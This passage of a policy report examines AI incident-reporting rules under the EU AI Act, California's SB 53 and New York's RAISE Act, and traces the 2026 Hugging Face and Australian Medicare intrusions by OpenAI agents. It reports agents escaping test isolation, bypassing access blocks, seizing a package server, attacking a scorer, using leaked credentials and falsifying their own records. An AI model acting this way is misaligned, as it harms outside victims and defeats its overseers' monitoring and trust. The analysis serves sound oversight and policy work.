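Some speakers wanted more than guidance. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University recommended a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to submit reports, according to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*. She argued that current records rely too much on second-hand accounts and contain too little information about the systems involved. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that the usual steps of incident response still apply to agents, but that investigations fail unless a company has already recorded what it needs to reproduce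 the agent's behaviour.

McGregor (2026) points out in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that governments are large users of AI, so they have their own interest in collecting reports of accidents and malfunctions. Even without new powers over developers, a government agency could start with the systems it runs itself. This would give it first-hand evidence from real use, though not the results of developers' internal tests.

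Japan's institute has also worked on incident response. One of its researchers gave a recorded talk at the workshop, and Raunak and Cihon listed its "Incident Response Approach Book" among the existing resources. Such a guide can help a company contain a failure, but the company may still keep the details to itself.

### The Network's focus on measurement

The Network consists of institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Under its new name, it has "re-focused its work" on the science of evaluation, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

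At a meeting in San Diego in 2025, members agreed on principles for good tests. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they begin, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and state how uncertain the results are. They should also consider different languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

By its 2026 meeting in Seoul, the Network had completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, bringing out a model's full abilities and keeping suitable logs. Singapore's institute added a paper on testing complete AI systems in realistic environments, and Canada's wrote about how much evaluators should publish. France's advised evaluators with limited resources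 to start from the decision a test is meant to inform.

AISI's two accounts show that the Network members' current priority is to make tests comparable across countries. Neither account mentions collecting or exchanging incident reports. They also do not list any tasks that the Network dropped when it changed its focus, so they are not evidence that it ended earlier work on incidents when it was renamed.

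Some of this work is still useful for detecting incidents. In San Diego the members recommended reading transcripts to check that a test had worked, and AISI did the same in July to find out what its agents had done. The Network plans further guidance on agents, where AISI's lessons about internet access and live monitoring would fit well.

### Trust without legal powers

One argument for keeping safety institutes separate from regulators is that developers will show the institutes more. A company takes a risk when it gives outsiders an unreleased model and lets them switch off its safeguards. If the institute could fine the company for what it found, the company would have good reason to allow only the access the law required. AISI says it can disable the filters because it is a "trusted testing partner". Without that arrangement, it would have tested something closer to the public product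 in its July runs.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri see a weakness in this arrangement because AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, AISI said in September 2026 that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The same article mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, and on 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

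A British law could stop a developer from refusing access for its own convenience. It would help less if the developer's home government asked it to refuse, because the company would face conflicting demands and Britain has no major AI developer of its own. Narayan acknowledged this limit when he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

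Access to a model would not be enough for an institute to learn about incidents. If AISI had received a copy of the agent in the hospital case, it could have tested whether the agent guesses passwords. But without the developer's logs, it would not have known that the agent had already guessed one.

As a possible remedy for this, British ministers are looking at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. This is part of a package of measures the government announced in October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

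Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told ITPro that the package had no timetable and placed no obligation on AI developers. She also warned that a reporting duty might apply only to the victims, the operators of essential services. In the hospital case, the hospital, which never noticed the intrusion, would have to report it, and the developer would not.

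## Which laws oblige developers to report, and to whom?

As of December 2026, at least two laws oblige frontier developers to report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires them to report to the EU AI Office, and California's SB 53 to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. New York's RAISE Act will add a third duty on 1 January 2027. All three laws deal mainly with serious harm that has already happened, so developers usually don't have to report near misses. None makes individual reports public.

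| | AI Act, Article 55 | AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, as in California |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
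| Recipient | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | National authorities | Cal OES; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Confidentiality | Confidential; no duty to publish | Confidential; no duty to publish | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly report | No duty to disclose reports to the public |
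| Near misses | No | No | Only some cases of deception by a model | As in California |
| Internal use | Unclear before release | No | Yes | Probably, since the definition is the same |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | Not in practice | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 |

### Which developers the laws cover

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If a recruitment firm builds such software on a model covered by Article 55 and the software causes a serious incident, the firm may have to report to a national authority, and the model's developer may have to report to the AI Office.

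Only the second of these duties has much practical effect for now. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 73 can have little effect before then, because those rules determine which systems count as high-risk. The delay does not affect Article 55, which has applied since August 2025.

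Article 55 requires developers to report without "undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days. The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. A company that hasn't signed still has to report, but it has more room to argue about what "undue delay" means.

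California's law covers fewer models than the EU's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's figure. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as "large" and has extra duties. The 15-day deadline applies to all frontier developers, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, mentions it only for large ones. Only large developers can be fined for failing to report, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue must report but faces no fine if it doesn't.

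Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, that deals with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's SB 53 inspired it, but a law can follow California's approach without copying its thresholds. An earlier version of New York's act, for example, tied reports to 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage, though Sidhu and colleagues say that the final version adopted California's definition. The best source for the trigger, deadline and starting date in Illinois is therefore SB 315 itself.

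### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident in four parts. Two of them require a death or bodily injury and two do not.

The first part of the definition concerns a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or theft, is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, this part of the definition would not require the developer to tell California.

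SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a second, slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, in which property damage is enough for an incident involving model weights to count. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but doesn't add to what companies have to report.

The second part is harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises. For a risk to be catastrophic, it has to be foreseeable that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

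- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Property damage can be enough, even if nobody is hurt. If a model wiped the records of several large banks without being instructed to, that might qualify. A fall in the developer's share price would not count toward the billion-dollar threshold, because the law excludes losses in the value of equity. The law is slightly ambiguous about whether the actual harm must reach these thresholds or whether smaller harm from the same kind of event would be enough. The first reading is more natural, and companies would surely prefer it.

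The third part is loss of control of a frontier model, which again must cause death or bodily injury. One injured person is enough, so this part requires far less harm than a catastrophe does. But the statute doesn't define "loss of control", and agents on computer networks rarely cause bodily harm. In the invented hospital case, the agent would have had to disrupt a patient's treatment to meet this requirement.

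Only the fourth part can cover an event that has not yet caused harm outside the company. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". It excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

SB 53 excludes only tests that set out to provoke deception. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, suggests a broader exclusion when it describes the law as covering certain incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation". If a developer tests how well a model can hack and the model hides its actions from the staff, the exclusion should not apply, because the test was not designed to provoke deception.

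The other conditions are harder to meet. Suppose the agent in the hospital case had deleted the login from its own logs to hide it from its developer. That would have been deception, and the test, which asked the agent to compile figures on hospital beds, was not designed to make it deceive. The developer would still have to decide whether one hidden login shows a materially increased risk of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. A cautious company might report it, but another could conclude in good faith that it doesn't have to.

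To be a critical safety incident in California, the deception must also be aimed at the developer. The agent that pressured a code reviewer in AISI's July tests deceived an outsider and injured nobody, so on those facts its conduct would not qualify.

This narrow definition fits poorly with one of the law's stated purposes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended adverse event reporting so that governments could understand harms that arise as people use the models. The Legislature's findings also mention monitoring the effects of AI after deployment, but most of those effects will never reach the law's reporting threshold. SB 53 is better suited to alerting officials to disasters than to collecting evidence about ordinary failures. A Cal OES spokesperson defended this narrower role, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended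 to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

### The European list of harms

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is a list of outcomes, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full. An incident or malfunction has to lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
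- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One victim can be enough, and the harm need not be physical. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejected women could fall under the third item, but SB 53 would not cover it. The hospital case could also qualify if the agent had opened patients' files, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. The case probably would not qualify if the agent read only a list of file names. The Code of Practice's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches suggests that its drafters expected developers to report serious break-ins even when nobody was hurt.

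California's law is stricter than Europe's about deception. If a developer catches a model disabling its monitoring and stops it in time, the event may be reportable in California, but in Europe it would be a near miss, which falls outside the definition of a serious incident. The Code of Practice mentions near misses only as background that a developer might add to a report about an actual serious incident. Neither law covers everything the other does, so a company operating in both places has to check each event against both.

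SB 53 also differs in how it treats internal use. It covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, and the official report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. These summaries give California information about unreleased models that few other governments have, but they contain the company's assessment of potential risks and don't have to list actual incidents.

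EU law is less clear about models that exist only inside the laboratory, because Article 55 applies to companies that place a model on the European market. The Code, however, refers to incidents over a model's whole lifecycle. GovAI recommends that reporting rules in both the EU and the American states explicitly cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as near misses.

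### When the deadline starts, and what the report contains

In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. This is fair to a company that could not have known earlier, but it also means that a slow search of the logs does not by itself break the deadline. Under a rule like California's, the reporting period for the Australian portal breach would have started only when OpenAI found the breach, about two months after it happened. Under the Code of Practice, the reporting period also starts when a company learns that its model was involved, and New York's 72 hours will start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

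If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, SB 53 requires the developer to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This can be any police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The statute doesn't limit this to agencies in California, so a developer whose AI agent endangered patients in a foreign hospital might have to notify an authority in that country. No other part of SB 53 could require a developer to notify a foreign authority. The law also imposes no general duty to tell the hospital.

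California requires a report to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. No separate item covers the model's version or the country where the harm occurred. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The EU's Code of Practice calls for more, including a root-cause analysis, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

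### Who can read the reports

Cal OES may share reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The list does not include foreign governments, other states or other developers. Journalists cannot obtain the reports under the California Public Records Act because the Legislature exempted the reports, reasoning that their contents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

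The exemption has no end date, so it still protects a report about a flaw that the developer fixed years ago.

California could also end up without some of the reports. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer that follows it then counts as complying with SB 53, even if the federal standard doesn't require any report to California. If Congress passed a reporting law, the state might have to ask the federal government what Californian companies had reported.

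The EU AI Act's confidentiality rules protect the reports. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under Articles 55 and 73 go to different parts of the EU system, and that no one has a mandate to combine or publish them. According to GovAI, the EU regime also doesn't require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

### Do other countries require reports?

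Mengesha and colleagues write that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction other than the EU, California and New York "mandates AI-specific incident reporting or encourages voluntary reporting". Illinois has since added such a law. The claim also overstated the absence of such measures in China.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since August 2023. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers unlawful content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also report people who use the service for illegal activities. For example, a provider that found fraudsters using its image generator for a celebrity scam would have to report them, and the scam would be an AI incident under the OECD's definition.

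These duties still differ considerably from the European and Californian ones. They depend on whether content or conduct is unlawful, not on how much harm a model has done, and they fit poorly when an agent hacks into a hospital without any user wanting it to. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, which aren't specific to AI, could cover such a case. Mengesha and colleagues' claim therefore holds only if "incident reporting" means reports of serious malfunctions and excludes misuse.

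The claim is more accurate for South Korea. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies whose systems exceed a training-compute threshold to set up a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to submit the results of these measures to the science ministry. As enacted, the provision sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident. The ministry could learn about a company's procedures without hearing of any incident, as with the Hiroshima questionnaire.

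The second half of the claim, about voluntary reporting, is hard to defend because G7 members such as Japan, Canada and Britain encourage such reporting through the Hiroshima Code.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment covers arrangements in general, so some of these countries may have no binding law.

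### What the authorities have published

There are no public figures on how many critical safety incidents developers have reported to California since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Cal OES's web page for the state's confidential reporting portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains how to submit a report but gives no totals.

The law doesn't require Cal OES to produce its first annual report until 1 January 2027, and the state's register of such documents, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists that day as the due date. The report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The agency must review developers' submissions but can choose whether to review those from the public. Because there are so few frontier developers, a properly anonymised report may contain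 little more than a count of incidents.

That count could be zero. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, a Cal OES official said that even the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A count of zero would not show whether developers are complying, because it could mean either that no qualifying incident had occurred or that a developer had failed to report one.

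The EU AI Office publishes no tally of Article 55 reports, and the Act doesn't oblige it to. One notification is publicly known, because GovAI reports that OpenAI informed EU authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion. New York will have no reports to publish until its law takes effect.

### Enforcement so far

There is no public record of a penalty for an unreported incident under any of these laws. In California, only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, with revenue just above $500 million. The AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026.

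California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion. In a separate complaint, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI released its latest models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). California's SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own safety frameworks, so OpenAI could be fined if the Attorney General agrees. The publishing requirement may be easier to enforce than incident reporting, because outsiders can see when a document is missing but may not learn of an unreported incident.

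The federal government may also challenge the state law, SB 53. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a US Department of Justice litigation task force is targeting California's AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended wider incident reporting, but UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts.

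## Who learned what, and when, in the AI agent intrusions of 2026?

The companies involved brought the two best-documented intrusions of 2026 to light, rather than any monitor, questionnaire or reporting law. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in itself and announced it before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Australia's government learned of a June intrusion into a statistics website for Medicare, its national health insurance system, from an email OpenAI sent 84 days later.

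### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The Hugging Face intrusion grew out of a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' maximum capabilities, and it intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Many tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

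The agents got out through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They also left notes for each other on the server.

OpenAI had seen signs of this well before July. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes three occasions:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission.
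- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the package server had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it.

OpenAI closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders who handled the July response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of this communication in May. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others, a fair reading of OpenAI's own account.

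In May, agents in training had already found leaked Hugging Face login credentials and used some of them without permission to create a repository and a small application on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion. The May incident was an early case of agents using other people's accounts on an outside service, and only OpenAI had the logs needed to explain it.

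### How the two companies found they had the same incident

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, collected internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion within days. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then it had reported the attack to law enforcement and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data.

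Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the attack, but not which model powered the agents. It first tried to analyse the log with commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it used an openly available model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Even a well-equipped victim that can describe an intrusion in detail may therefore be unable to name the model's developer on an incident form.

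OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's agents had since broken further into the company's own network, and an alert about that intrusion led OpenAI to them on 19 July. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

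OpenAI first announced its role on 21 July, writing that its security team had discovered the activity "internally" (OpenAI, 2026). This was true of the 19 July alert but left out how much luck was involved. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, that alert would not have occurred, and Hugging Face's public disclosure alone had not led OpenAI to suspect its own models.

OpenAI also notified EU authorities, according to GovAI, while California officials said the intrusion fell below the state's reporting threshold. The public learned what had happened from the two companies and, in late August, from outside researchers, not from the EU notification or the California officials' statement.

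### What the August investigations could examine

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page technical report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's premises, about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent acted as coordinator and, while it was active, issued about a tenth of all assignments.

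In July OpenAI wrote that its models had broken in to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check how they got the answers, so the attack could not have improved their results. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason for breaking in.

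The researchers also found that agents had tried to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had succeeded in making it look as if it had run a different command. The falsifications were small, but they affect evidence that every later investigation depends on.

OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. Fortune (2026) reports that it covered 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI allowed them to go back to 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. A regulator would probably most want to know why the warnings of May and June had led to so little, but the outside researchers did not examine this because of the limits on their scope, and OpenAI is reviewing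 it itself.

The analysis was a serious outside study of the agents but not an audit of OpenAI, and its independence is open to argument. OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the engagement. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The researchers acknowledge that they made some editorial judgements so as not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. But OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice when they raised questions or pointed out gaps. They stand by their conclusions, one of which corrected the company's first explanation.

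The data also lacked a small part of the agents' communication, and the transcripts were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. After the Medicare statistics portal refused it access, the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files. The portal held aggregate figures that researchers use, and the government found no sign that the agent had seen anyone's personal information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the data as "not particularly sensitive" and compared the agent to someone climbing a low fence, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*.

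Australia's security agencies did not notice the breach. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government documents tabled in November, OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face incident and had logged it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

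The mailbox that politicians complained loudly about caused little of the delay. Staff saw the email on 11 September. OpenAI had waited at least 29 days before sending it, and the news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds that Services Australia informed the national cyber security centre on 15 September. The government was not confident it understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two days later.

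Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news story and so a weak source, reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. The meeting may have been an earlier opportunity to raise the breach, but the story does not establish whether Altman knew about it by then. It also reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

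Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to establish more facts before contacting anyone, but now thought it better to inform people "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, so they did not think of contacting ministers.

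Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, the company was reviewing tests back to November 2025 at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By then it had confirmed access to data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

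In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from its review of why security agencies had missed the intrusion. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the government published neither the findings nor the review itself. The public still has no official explanation of why the agencies missed the intrusion.

### The delays compared

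The table counts from 11 July for Hugging Face and from 18 June for the Medicare portal.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The victim knew of the intrusion | Within 5 days | 85 days |
| OpenAI knew of its own role | 9 days | At most 55 days |
| OpenAI told the victim | 9 days | 84 days |
| The public knew of the intrusion | 5 days | 98 days |
| The public knew OpenAI was responsible | 10 days | 98 days |

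OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it linked itself to the intrusion. In the Medicare case, it waited about a month after finding the breach to tell the victim. The main difference was probably the pressure on OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already gone public and was investigating, whereas nobody in Canberra knew about the breach. The Medicare breach was the smaller incident, but it stayed secret almost ten times as long as it took to attribute the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI.

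### The other cases of the year

Fewer details are available for the other cases. Some of them, including most of the six that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September, were misbehaviour in tests rather than intrusions. The Indian Express and The Standard together describe four or five of the six. The count is uncertain because both describe a model that put a document online and then cited it as a source, but The Indian Express dates this to October 2025 and The Standard to May 2026. These could be the same event. Willison (2026) describes a further case from a test run by Irregular, a security company that works for OpenAI. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a set-up mistake let the model reach and attack the real one.

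A dash in the table means that the date or the authority is open, not that the developer told nobody.

| Case | Event | Known to the developer | Public | Revealed by | Authority told | Delay until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model cites a document it put online itself | October 2025 | – | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI | – | About 11 months |
| OpenAI agents share work files over the public internet | April 2026 | – | 16 September | OpenAI | – | About 5 months |
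| OpenAI model suggests inventing data or hiding errors | May 2026 | – | 16 September | OpenAI | – | About 4 months |
| Test version of GPT-6 Astra tells itself to ignore its developer's instructions | August 2026 | August | 16 September | OpenAI | – | About 1 month |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Spring 2026 | Before the press report | Early September | Reuters | – | Several months |
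| Real website attacked in Irregular's test | – | – | 5 August | OpenAI | – | – |
| British institute's test runs | 25–28 July | – | By 5 August | The institute and OpenAI | The institute is a government body | At most 11 days |
| Anthropic model files visa applications | May and August 2026 | – | – | Anthropic | – | – |
| Other cases at Anthropic and Meta | – | – | – | The companies | – | Months |
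| OpenAI agent hacks a New South Wales government site | About the end of September | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | OpenAI | New South Wales government | About a week |

Developers revealed most of these cases themselves. The exceptions are the British runs, which the institute noticed through its own security monitoring, and the wiki case, which came out through the press. In the wiki case, the agents improvised a message board, as in the Hugging Face case, but on an outside website rather than on OpenAI's own package server. Fortune (2026) reported that the wiki case renewed doubts about how openly AI companies disclose their models' failures.

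The delays seem to get shorter over the year, from 11 months to about a week. Some of this shortening may be real, since Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI now monitors models as they run in training, which is how it could alert New South Wales within 48 hours. But recent events can only appear in the table if someone disclosed them quickly. If an intrusion happened in August and OpenAI doesn't disclose it until next summer, it is missing from the table now and would lengthen the average once added.

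### Would the definitions have covered the two main cases?

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Incident | Hazard, possibly an incident |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Arguable | Probably not |
| California, critical safety incident | No, according to state officials | No |

The OECD's definition covers the Hugging Face intrusion most easily. Agents copied private code and forced the company to rebuild machines, which is harm to property and perhaps a violation of intellectual property rights. In the Medicare case, the agent read figures that the government later published anyway, but the government had to close the portal and move the data. Someone who counts that disruption as harm could call the event an incident.

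Whether EU law required the Hugging Face intrusion to be reported depends on how serious the damage was and whether the agents reached personal data. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and it is unclear whether the AI Act's reporting duty covers such models. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part, so the company could not safely have assumed it was exempt. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but it may have done so as a precaution rather than because it considered the event a serious incident.

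California's answer is worth re-examining because a state official gave it on 10 August, 16 days before the finding about falsified transcripts became public. Three of the law's four categories clearly do not apply, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception should not apply to ExploitGym.

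OpenAI would still have a good defence. The falsifications were small, the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and the law also requires the deception to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But when 700 agents attack another company's systems and some of them alter their records, a regulator should at least want to see the evidence before deciding. The official may have had non-public information. There is no sign that the state reconsidered the question after the August reports.

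The Medicare case fails California's test more clearly, because the agent got past a website's barriers and is not known to have deceived OpenAI. If the case had qualified, a report would have been due by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before OpenAI's email.

### What the databases recorded

The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare intrusion as Incident 1707. It dates the event to 18 June, when the agent got in, and names OpenAI in the title. The database's *Government of Australia* shows six news reports for the incident, and another copy of the page shows five, so the editors evidently add new coverage to the existing record. They classify the event as an incident although nobody outside the agent interrupted it, presumably because reading non-public files is an alleged harm in itself.

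AIM dates its entry on the same breach to 10 November, 145 days after the event. In a timeline based on AIM's dates, the intrusion could appear after the hearing about it.

The Hugging Face case would be difficult for AIM for a different reason. Coverage began on 16 July, so AIM's four-day window for adding articles would have closed on about 20 July, a day before OpenAI identified itself. An entry from the first days could describe an attack by unknown AI agents, and AIM would record the news about OpenAI as a second event unless its search for duplicates joined the two. Even if they were joined, the fields AIM filled in at the start might not name the developer.

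### The cases that nobody can count

All these dates come from incidents that someone chose to disclose or happened to discover, so they cannot show how long a typical intrusion stays hidden. On 28 July OpenAI reported "a small number of cases" in which its models had used leaked credentials on other services. By the October hearing it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI needs these organisations' permission to name them and otherwise publishes only a general account.

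Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had also searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no comparable breach of an Australian government website. This is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders cannot repeat the search. METR, which has had access to several companies, documented dozens more incidents across all the major developers in its *Frontier Risk Report*, according to The Decoder.

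## Do these channels pass information to one another?

These channels mostly do not pass information to one another. Safety institutes' findings reach the OECD's monitor, AIM, only through newspaper coverage. Reports under the EU's AI Act go to the EU AI Office, which also belongs to the institutes' Network. The table grades each possible link by the public evidence for it. A grade of "Nothing found" does not rule out a confidential exchange.

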